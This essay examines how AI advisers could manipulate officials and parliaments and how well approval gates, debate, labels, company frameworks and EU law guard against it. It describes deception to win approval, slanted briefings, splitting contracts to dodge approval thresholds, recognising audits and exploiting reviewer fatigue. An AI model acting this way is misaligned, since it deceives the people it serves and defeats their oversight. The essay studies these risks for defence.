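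That distinction works well for cars but less well for a power grid. Matching supply to demand every second is a technical job, while deciding which districts lose electricity during a shortage is political. The software that runs the grid needs a rule for that decision. A government could set the rule itself and leave the rest to the software. But if it asked the software to recommend a rule and revise it after each shortage, it might hand over the political decision without meaning to.

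None of these executives defended handing government over to AI. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* comes closer, arguing that "it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to aligned AI". Its reasons are that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned system might get them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. Amodei's objection would still apply, because he thinks self-determination matters even when someone else would decide better.

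The case for handing over control also depends on people knowing that the system is aligned, which a long record of good advice can't prove. Voters would probably ask AI systems to help them evaluate the proposal, and a misaligned system would have good reason to recommend itself.

A referendum on handing government to AI would probably fail today, because so many Americans want to keep AI under human control. But governments can delegate tasks to AI one at a time without asking voters, as Virginia's governor did when he told every state agency to use the same software.

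## Would a human approval gate prevent manipulation?

An approval gate would stop an AI system from acting without permission, but it wouldn't reliably stop manipulation, because a manipulator tries to get permission. In the energy ministry example, the gate worked as designed, and nothing happened until the minister signed.

How much a human approval gate helps depends on how the proposal was chosen for the minister to review and whether the minister is able to judge it.

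### The case for a gate

With an approval gate, grid software could not cut off a city at three in the morning unless a person agreed. A reviewer would recognize most harmful plans, so this requirement would stop most of what a faulty or hostile system might do. The delay also gives auditors and journalists time to notice false claims. Approval leaves a record as well, and the ministry's files still contain the sentence about the foreign regulator, with the date and the name of the official who accepted it. Ministers also have a reason to check what they sign, because the minister can lose office over the contract.

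An approval gate also gives some protection against manipulation, because a system that needs approval has to make its case to people, who may disbelieve it or show it to someone else. In AISI's July 2026 evaluation, a frontier model deceived people to try to win approval for a change, but the attempt failed.

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman proposed an unusually strict gate. He was thinking about a future in which AI systems do what their developers intend but end up running companies, and perhaps armies and governments, because they are faster and easier to manage than people. He suggested building capable systems so that they ask a human before any consequential action, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits before approving it, so the system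 might have to teach them the background and even quiz them.

Schulman called his own idea "deeply flawed". It would slow things down, so there would be a lot of pressure to get rid of it. He was more worried that regulators, once involved, would stop AI from doing work it should do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them.

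The quiz is better than an approval button, but the system that needs the approval also writes the lesson and the questions. A minister could correctly answer every question about the costs of the grid contract and still wrongly believe that a foreign test took place.

Someone must also define "consequential". If the rule covers contracts above £1 million, a system could arrange thirty contracts of £900,000 each, worth £27 million in total, without approval. In Schulman's version, the model enforces the rule, so the rule works only if the model is already obedient. Political gates depend less on the model's obedience. If a constitution requires parliament to ratify a treaty, courts and civil servants won't treat an unratified one as binding.

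### Searching for a plan that people will approve

An approval gate can fail even if no system ever evades it. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a thought experiment in which a superintelligence with terrible aims can only design possible futures and show them to human inspectors, along with a plan for reaching each one. If the inspectors approve of a future, the plan goes ahead exactly as described. The superintelligence can't otherwise interfere, so it can do harm only through its choice of which futures to show.

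Armstrong thinks a superintelligence could still do enormous harm even if humans had to approve its plans. The inspectors' tests, however clever, are far simpler than the whole future they are testing, so the system can design a future that does well on every test but is horrible in ways the tests miss. Armstrong calls this a siren world. He imagines that it might look strange and a little frightening at first, then seem better each time the inspectors looked more closely, until they felt they were discovering what they had always valued.

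He then argues that a siren world could be chosen even if no one set out to design one. If such a world is possible, it is already among the possible futures, so a neutral program that searched all of them for the one inspectors would like best might find it and rank it first.

A search for the future that most impresses inspectors will favour futures that put all their resources into impressing inspectors, even if they conceal nothing horrible. Armstrong calls these marketing worlds. In a really good future, people would get on with their lives instead of constantly displaying their happiness to possible observers. The best-looking future is therefore unlikely to be the best one, and may be terrible.

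The same reasoning applies to a plan for a power grid, and the result depends heavily on how many plans are searched. Suppose one possible grid plan in a thousand is good, and one in a million is a siren, a plan that looks better than any good one but would do great damage. Suppose also that a computer generates plans at random and submits the one officials would like best.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding a good plan | Chance that a siren wins |
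|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These rates are invented, but as long as sirens are much rarer than good plans, searching more widely helps at first and then becomes dangerous. The official sees a single plan in every case and can't tell from reading it how many others the computer rejected.

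Adding another check doesn't solve the problem if the search can take the check into account. If an automated test screens the plans before a committee reads them, the search will select a plan that passes the test and appeals to the committee. A check helps more if the search can't predict it or learn from its results.

Small-scale evidence suggests that selection for approval works this way. After Wen and colleagues trained a model on people's approval, evaluators accepted a larger share of its wrong answers. The training favoured answers that seemed right to a hurried reviewer, although the model wasn't searching through finished plans.

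Some of Armstrong's readers objected that he hadn't shown the most appealing plan to be worse than a random one. They argued that if approval is the best available guide to what is good, the plan with the most approval should still be the best choice. In ordinary cases they are right. Suppose a plan's appeal is its real merit plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, the most appealing of 1,000 plans will be about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the most appealing of a million about 3.4. Officials will think these plans are twice as far above average as they are, but they still gain from the wider search.

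The objection fails if a few plans have errors far bigger than a bell curve would produce, as the sirens in the table do. In a large enough search, those plans win because of their errors, so their appeal is almost no evidence of merit. Armstrong also replied that appeal and merit compete for resources, just as a world with as many bananas as possible probably has no apples. It is an open question which picture fits politics better. But a system that understood officials extremely well would be much better than chance at finding the rare plan that they badly misjudge.

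### Searching less

Armstrong's main remedy is to limit the search to realistic choices. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁵ = 33,554,432 possible futures, which is few enough to make a siren unlikely. Because people chose these decisions for their importance, at least one of the futures is likely to be acceptable. He preferred this to sampling futures at random. A thousand random futures would almost certainly include no sirens, but they probably wouldn't include anything good either, and he guessed that finding good ones would take at least a trillion.

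One reader suggested taking the first acceptable option, and Armstrong agreed that this was better. In the grid example, about one in a thousand of the plans that officials would accept is a siren, so the first acceptable plan has that same chance of being one, however long the search takes. The most appealing of a million plans is a siren 63% of the time.

Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced, resembles this idea but is more formal. It ranks plans from an ordinary source, such as those civil servants would write, and picks one at random from, say, the top tenth. If one in a million of the civil servants' plans would be a disaster, at most ten in a million of the quantilizer's choices will be, because in the worst case all the disasters are in the top tenth.

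All these remedies depend on where the plans come from. An official who accepts the first adequate plan from an AI system sees only that plan, but the system may have compared a million others while drafting it. Armstrong recognised this. Some of his 25 decisions might be about which AI systems to switch on, and he called it "absolutely crucial" that none of those systems was trying to maximise the inspectors' approval.

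When a government knows that a goal is faulty, it may be reasonable to pursue that goal less effectively, because the difference between a decent grid plan and an excellent one is small compared with the harm a siren could do. Another reader was horrified by this idea, and it would indeed be strange in most of engineering.

It may also be hard to build a system that keeps aiming only for "good enough". *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent whose goal is to be 90% sure it has made ten paperclips. One easy way to reach that goal is to turn itself into an agent that makes as many paperclips as it can, and the goal gives it no reason to avoid making a trillion.

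### Honest approval of a bad plan

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that people can approve a bad plan even when an AI system doesn't deceive them in the narrow sense, because true statements in the right order can convince them of too much. If developers keep whichever honest plans people like best, that selection will favour plans that appeal to people's blind spots, even if the system has no manipulative thoughts.

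Steiner's simplest example is King Midas, who really did want everything he touched to turn to gold and didn't think about food. Real mistakes would be less obvious. People might not think to ask about an effect they would care about, or they might judge a plan by respectable measures that leave out much of life. They might also grow attached to a plan and explain its problems away. Steiner suggests that a plan could appeal to an inspector's politics so strongly that refusing it would feel like letting the other side win, and he expects he would be fooled too.

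He also worries about indirect plans, which tell people to learn more and then use a procedure to decide what to do. For instance, a law might set up a council that can rewrite its own rules. Members of parliament could understand every word of that law and still not know where a hundred revisions would lead.

Steiner argues that a plan can be bad even if well-informed people honestly approve of it, because approval on the day is only one sign of what people value. Others include how they choose to live, what they would think after calm reflection, and what they will think in ten years. A plan that wins because of its appeal on the day may do badly on all the others, just as people sometimes regret things they signed up for with full information.

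In politics, however, someone would have to judge that the voters' honest approval was mistaken, and a body that could overrule them might be more dangerous than the bad plan. Steiner's argument therefore supports giving voters a way to reverse a decision much more strongly than it supports giving anyone a veto over them.

### How carefully do people review?

Real reviewers often lack the patience and thoroughness of Armstrong's inspectors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of people using Claude Code, a programming agent that can ask for approval before it runs each command. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through, replaced one of the approval requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17%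 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is between different groups of testers, and those with long sessions may have differed in other ways. Adding reviewers would help, but if each had an independent 13.6% chance of catching the command, it would take 16 of them to reach a 90% chance that at least one did. Real reviewers tend to miss the same things, so more would probably be needed.

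In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's individual requests, which could be sensible, since most requests are probably harmless. But when Claude presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. They sometimes reject harmless plans because they want changes, so this figure doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones.

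Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results. It published them to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most requests for approval. It also reports that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more code changes. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

The testers also had less reason to be careful than a member of parliament would. They worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, while a member of parliament has a reputation to lose and opponents who look for mistakes. But the test was too easy in one way, because the command was plainly dangerous. A manipulative system would make its proposal look safe, and could submit it when reviewers are tired.

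Reviewers may also not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. The requests showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files, and a short, routine-looking command could run a script containing anything. Similarly, someone who approves a bill adopting "the technical standards in Annex 4" without reading Annex 4 may not know what those standards require.

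A long history of approvals is weak evidence that people trust a system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

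### Do officials defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, either by following bad advice or by missing a problem the machine didn't flag. Little of the research involves politicians, and the results for other professionals are mixed.

The EU Policy Lab (2025) found that, in hiring and lending, professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow an AI system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. According to the European Commission's summary, the study had 1,411 participants, and in interviews they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some of them may therefore have noticed the discrimination and followed the system anyway, which better information wouldn't fix.

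Other evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. Five of the nine that did used online workers who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly.

Military training may also help people resist wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets gave an answer, saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI's advice was wrong and they could check it by eye, they had an estimated 8% chance of switching to the wrong answer, compared with 18% for members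 of the public of similar age and education. The public had taken the test three years earlier, so training may not explain the whole difference.

In experiments on judging teachers, people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's. In one experiment, though, participants followed advice from either source more readily when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority would perform poorly. An adviser that knew an official's prejudices could exploit them by giving advice that fits them.

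So officials don't accept whatever a machine recommends. But the errors in these experiments weren't chosen by a system that could predict who would notice them. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review that found people make more of these mistakes when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The ministry official's assistant had been right for a year, which would make such mistakes more likely.

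It can be hard to establish how quickly people approve decisions in practice. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports from an active conflict that officers approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the outcomes reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the crucial approval came when commanders accepted that level, before any individual target reached a reviewer.

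### What a useful gate needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. For political decisions, the evidence supports six conditions that are more specific.

1. Reviewers need information that the AI system doesn't control. It also helps if they reach a view before seeing the system's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). Explanations from the system can make over-reliance worse, unless checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.
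2. They need to be competent without the system's help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes planting faults and measuring how many reviewers find unaided.
3. They need enough time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether time pressure increases automation bias, but nobody can check a document they haven't had time to read.
4. They should face few decisions, because attention seems to fall as requests pile up.
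5. They must be able to refuse. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. An official who never overrules a system known to make mistakes probably isn't reviewing it.
6. The decision should be reversible, since even a good gate will sometimes let a bad proposal through.

According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people overseeing high-risk AI systems to be able to understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Many of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

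### A parliament votes on an AI-drafted treaty

Suppose an AI system drafts a 900-page treaty that would put the power grids of five countries under shared software. The treaty creates a council that can revise the software's rules without asking the countries' parliaments again, and a country that wants to leave must give ten years' notice. One of the parliaments will vote on it in a month.

This gate has the advantage of requiring only one vote, which everyone knows is important. But that vote covers hundreds of separate choices, and many parliaments can only accept or reject a treaty as a whole. Reading the treaty once would take about 31 hours at 500 words a page. A committee could do that in a month, but most members of parliament would rely on a summary, which the same AI system might well have written.

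The committee could hire engineers and lawyers and test them with planted errors. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 real ones. If the real errors are equally easy to find, there are about 40 real errors in total, so about ten remain. But a manipulative system would hide its most important clause far better than anyone hides a planted error, so the estimate would be too low in the case the test was meant to catch.

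Getting independent information is probably the easiest improvement. Parliament could commission its own trial of the software, or ask a regulator whether a test mentioned in the briefing actually took place. In the energy ministry, one phone call would have exposed the false sentence. Such checks work well against invented facts but much less well against carefully selected true ones.

Members are free to vote no, but doing so may have serious consequences by the time they vote. If the other four countries have ratified the treaty and the government has already started closing power stations, a no vote could lead to electricity shortages. A system that advised the government could have recommended those closures a year earlier, each for a sensible reason.

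The system can also revise a rejected treaty and resubmit it. Members might become suspicious after the third draft, but with each rejection the system would learn more about what they notice, so its drafts would become harder to fault without necessarily becoming better.

Reversibility is the treaty's weakest point. Parliament could insist on one year's notice, pay to keep human operators trained, and make the council's revisions lapse unless members renew them. It could also require a larger majority for joining than for leaving. These changes would protect the country from an unnoticed mistake better than extra reading time would.

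A superintelligence could steer even a parliament that met all six conditions by withholding options from it. Members might approve a treaty without knowing that a simpler agreement between two countries would have met the same need. They could also understand the treaty perfectly and want the wrong thing, as Midas did.

The conditions are also expensive to maintain. A parliament that spends a month and several million pounds checking one treaty would struggle to do the same for fifty a year, and countries that checked less would get the benefits sooner. After twenty treaties without a scandal, it would be hard to persuade members to pay for another full review.

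## Which other safeguards would help?

A parliament that lacks the resources to examine fifty AI-drafted treaties a year could try to reduce the number that contain problems. Some safeguards would remove an AI system's reason to interfere. Others would keep it away from voters and officials, or weaken its effect on them. Nobody can test these measures against a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from simulations and from experiments with much weaker systems.

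### Removing the motive

In the briefing example, the system earned 10 points if officials approved a proposal and lost 1 point for slanting its advice. Slanting was worth the penalty because it changed what the officials believed. A developer could still reward approval but give no credit for approval that the system gained by changing the officials' beliefs.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) shows how to do this with a causal influence diagram. In the briefing example, arrows run from the system's choice of briefing to the officials' beliefs, from their beliefs to approval, and from approval to the reward. Another arrow runs directly from the briefing to the reward, because the system loses a point for slanting the briefing. The system has an incentive to control the officials' beliefs if a path of arrows leads from its choice, through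 those beliefs, to its reward.

The developer can calculate the reward as if the arrow from the briefing to the beliefs didn't exist, although the arrow can't be removed in reality because officials will read the briefing. To do this, the developer estimates what officials would have believed after some default action, such as a standard balanced briefing, and scores every briefing as if they held those beliefs. Since a balanced briefing wins approval 40% of the time, both briefings now get 0.4 × 10 = 4 points for approval, and the slanted one still loses a point.

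| | Ordinary score | Score with beliefs held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced briefing | 4 | 4 |
| Slanted briefing | 6 | 3 |

This method is attractive because nobody has to define good political beliefs or recognise manipulation when it happens, and the system can still respond to people's views. In one of the simulations, a person blocks an agent's shortest route to an ice cream, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective goes the long way round unless the person has already fallen in. A political adviser built this way would adapt to a change in public opinion without trying to cause one.

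Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in whatever they see. Removing the system's incentive to change users' tastes slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it, and the recommendations were not noticeably less accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable under such effects, because people are influenced from many directions. That is less true of someone who gets all their political information from one assistant.

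It is also hard to know what people would have believed without the system's influence. For influence over more than one step, experiments alone can't show this, so developers need a simulation or further assumptions. Good advisers are also supposed to change beliefs, but in the table, the system gets no credit for telling officials something true that they needed to know. It would need a separate reward for accuracy, and someone would have to judge accuracy without being swayed by the system.

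All this addresses only the first step toward manipulation, having a reason to interfere, and only when that reason comes from training. A company that wanted its grid software approved would not use the method. A superintelligence might also end training with goals that differ from the reward its developers designed, and achieving those goals could still depend on what people believe.

### Written rules for the model

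Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI has since revised the document, including on 29 October 2026, when it announced *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The October 2026 version left this commitment unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

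The new version does address political flattery. In one example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should report what supporters and critics think of it, rather than quietly giving the Democratic view. The new version also warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose.

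A rule like this helps only if the model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against the developers' own rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average but lower on avoiding political manipulation. Current models may do better, since GPT-4.1 is now old and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 document that its products didn't yet fully reflect the rules. But an auditor has to decide whether an answer was manipulative, and a superintelligence that used only true facts, chosen for their effect, might pass every time. It might also recognise which conversations were audits.

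### Competing advisers

A ministry could ask a second AI system to argue against the first. This acts on the third link, the effectiveness of the influence. In the energy ministry's case, the second system would have had good reason to point out that no foreign regulator had tested the software.

AI safety researchers have studied a formal version of this called debate. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which answer is right. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer, whether or not it is right.

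*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges and ten unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. The share of judges who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), even though judges could question the adviser.

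The gain is real but less impressive than it looks. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject, which helps explain why the judges' overall accuracy began below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made every judge unsure enough to guess, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points, over half the observed gain. The percentages also appear to come from only 92 judges, too few to show that they did better than guessing after the debate. A weighted vote among several human judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

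*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found similar results for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy fell much more, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among people with mainstream views when the single adviser argued against what they believed. A persuasive system can therefore mislead even people who start out mostly right, and hearing an opposing voice as well seems to protect them.

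Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI model is less promising. In one test by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0% in the same test, though that drop could be due to chance.

A superintelligence would strain debate, though debate holds up better than a single adviser does. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges with a single adviser agreed with it more often when it was stronger, and so became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of oversight in four games. In them, debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

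Mathematical proofs show that debate can catch dishonest systems using very few human judgments. But as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains, these proofs treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, so they don't cover a judge who makes mistakes. A manipulative debater would look for those mistakes. Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that a dishonest debater can win if the judge errs systematically. A jury of people with different biases may reduce this risk.

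Debate also needs a question with a right answer, such as whether a regulator tested the software. When the question is whether a cheaper grid is worth the operators' jobs, debaters can help people see what is at stake but can't show that one side is correct.

### Advisers that share a blind spot

Competing advisers can share mistakes, like the five offices that relied on one model, even when the advisers are built on different models. Suppose three advisers each have a 10% chance of missing a false claim, and half of each adviser's misses come from errors in training text that all three share. All three will then miss the claim just over 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their errors were independent. Adding more advisers with the same training couldn't bring that rate below 5%.

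Shared goals would be worse, because two copies of a model could argue fiercely about the cost of the grid software while neither mentioned the clause that makes the contract permanent. It would help to buy advisers from different developers and to reward one of them for each fault it finds. But developers train their models on overlapping text, and if one superintelligence were far ahead of every other system, there would be no equal system to argue against it.

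### Does spotting manipulation take as much skill as writing it?

A ministry could use an AI that reads incoming messages and warns officials about manipulation. This defender might not need to be able to win a debate, and it could arguably keep up with an attacker. Suppose the attacker drafts a thousand messages and sends the one it predicts will most mislead the minister. A defender that can predict the minister's reactions equally well will also predict that the message is misleading. It can then explain the likely mistake or advise the minister not to read on.

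This is encouraging only if attackers and defenders have similar abilities. A defender that predicts the minister's reactions less well than the attacker does will miss some of the attacks. A government facing a superintelligence would therefore need a second one that it could trust, which brings back the problem of knowing whether a system is honest.

Even a defender as capable as the attacker has less information, because it sees only the message that arrived and not the 999 that the attacker threw away. It can predict that the message will make the minister favour automation, but it can't tell whether the sender chose it for that reason or the evidence simply favours automation. Over time, repeated errors in the same direction may reveal manipulation. If honest mistakes are equally likely to favour either side, the chance that ten in a row all favour automation is about 0.1%. This test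 works for factual errors that the defender can recognise, but it works badly for arguments about values, where neither the minister nor the defender may know which conclusions are wrong.

Filters also create political risks. A filter that flags unusual changes of mind might flag a citizen who had honestly changed theirs. If everyone used such filters, people might avoid saying anything that other people's filters would flag, and public debate would slowly shift toward views that don't get flagged. Whoever controlled the filters would then have a new way to steer politics.

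### Limits on reach, volume and speed

Governments or platforms could restrict how many people an AI system reaches, which acts on the second link. Identity checks target AI swarms. If every account had to belong to a different verified person, a swarm of 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 identities, which would cost £200,000 at a hypothetical £20 to rent each one. That would deter a small campaign but not a government. Identity checks also expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as civil servants reporting corruption.

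A cap on automated political messages would reduce a campaign's effect roughly in proportion to the cut in its reach. In the earlier election example, a chatbot campaign that reached 20% of voters moved the margin by 0.53 percentage points. If a cap cut its reach to 2%, the margin would move by about 0.05 points. The cap would need a definition of a political message, which a one-sided explanation of electricity prices might not meet.

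Making AI's replies slower and shorter would act on the third link. AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers limited it to a human's pace and length, which is direct evidence for this measure. But developers compete on speed, and a voter who found one chatbot slow could switch to another. People can also run openly available models on their own computers, where no platform can enforce a limit.

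These limits work best against systems that approach large numbers of people uninvited. They do little about an assistant that people choose to consult, which needs only one account and may talk to hundreds of millions of users. They also don't protect a small group of decision-makers. An assistant limited to 12 factual claims a day could still make 3,000 to an official in a working year of 250 days, and a superintelligence might need only one well-chosen claim to sway a decision.

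### Labels

Labelling is a popular proposal because it is cheap and doesn't restrict anyone's speech. Stanford's institute for AI research, HAI, notes that the EU's AI Act requires those who deploy AI-generated or AI-manipulated content to label it. Two US bills introduced in 2023 would have created similar rules, but Congress didn't pass them.

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labels protect people from AI persuasion. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The labels did not significantly change how far the messages moved people's views, even though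 about 92% of the people who saw a label believed it.

People may have been judging the argument rather than its author, which is often sensible. Labels could still help people judge how many others agree with it. A reliable label on each AI-written post would have corrected the councillor who mistook a swarm's posts for residents' opinions. However, people who run covert swarms won't label their posts.

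The label adds nothing for an official who uses an AI assistant every morning, because the official already knows it is an AI. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested was more effective, so a useful label might have to include more, such as who pays for the system and what it is trying to achieve. But if a superintelligence had a hidden aim, such a label would be false without anyone knowing.

### What AI companies have committed to

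OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company prepares for severe harm from its most advanced models. It covered persuasion until April 2025, when *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework requires a model that reaches a "High" level in a tracked category to have sufficient safeguards before release, but persuasion no longer has a level that triggers this requirement.

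OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It didn't explain which of these criteria persuasion failed to meet. Even slow political influence could have results that are very hard to remedy, such as a rewritten constitution. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

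OpenAI brought manipulation back into its formal documents in May 2026 with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its plan for meeting its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations, as one of four systemic risks. It describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use a model after release.

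Monitoring makes sense against human-run campaigns, because a test before release can't show who will later use the model or with how many accounts. It is a weaker defence against a persuasive assistant, because a minister may have signed a contract by the time monitors notice a slant in the assistant's advice. The framework's examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and a manipulated election might not directly cause either.

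In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. It described improvements to monitoring, alignment and security but didn't mention persuasion.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, a threshold at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. The definition covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Applying it requires someone to decide which settings are high-stakes and how large a change is substantial.

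Google DeepMind also tests its models for manipulation with human participants, as it did with Gemini 3 Pro. Its researchers measure both whether a model changes people's minds and how often it uses manipulative tactics (Google DeepMind, 2026). The Gemini results suggest that the first measure matters more. No test of this kind lasts a year, so none can measure the effect of a year of daily advice.

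The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places harmful manipulation under misuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks, and deals with misalignment separately. Its approach to manipulation therefore focuses on people who use a model to manipulate others. Other tests, such as those for stealth, would have to detect a model that steered officials for its own ends. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes parts of the update but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgment, with little external accountability.

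### European law

The EU goes beyond voluntary commitments. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban covers a system only if it materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

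The ban covers systems that distort people's behaviour, whether or not that is their objective, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove intent. This helps against unintended bias. But the regulator must still show that the techniques were manipulative and that people would otherwise have decided differently. An experiment can show this for thousands of voters, but not for a single minister who signed a contract, because there is no control group. The ban would be even harder to apply to a briefing that contained only true facts.

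The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where a manipulated decision could do the most damage. Its duties fall on the companies and people who make or use AI systems, so its fines would not directly deter a misaligned superintelligence.

Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet some of the Act's other duties. By following it, they agree to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most capable models, including harmful manipulation, which is one of four risks listed in the code. OpenAI wrote its newer framework partly in response to this code. OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, but OpenAI has removed persuasion from that framework. A developer can thus follow the code while its methods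 for measuring manipulation are still at an early stage.

### Not building or deploying the system

Not building a superintelligence is the only safeguard that would rule out every step by which its own aims and abilities could lead to manipulation. People could still use weaker AI for propaganda.

Companies have shown that they can delay particular models. In August 2026 OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of its training and said that its largest planned training run of that type remained on hold. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's main concerns in August were cyberattacks and alignment. These delays were also temporary, so they don't show that all developers would stop for years.

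Keeping a model inside the company gives less protection than not building it. OpenAI's employees use unreleased models for practical work, so an unreleased system could advise the people who decide whether to release it. A government could also choose a narrower ban that keeps AI out of certain decisions, such as how to draft a treaty or change election law. Officials might evade this ban by asking a chatbot at home, but the country would lose far less than if it gave up the technology.

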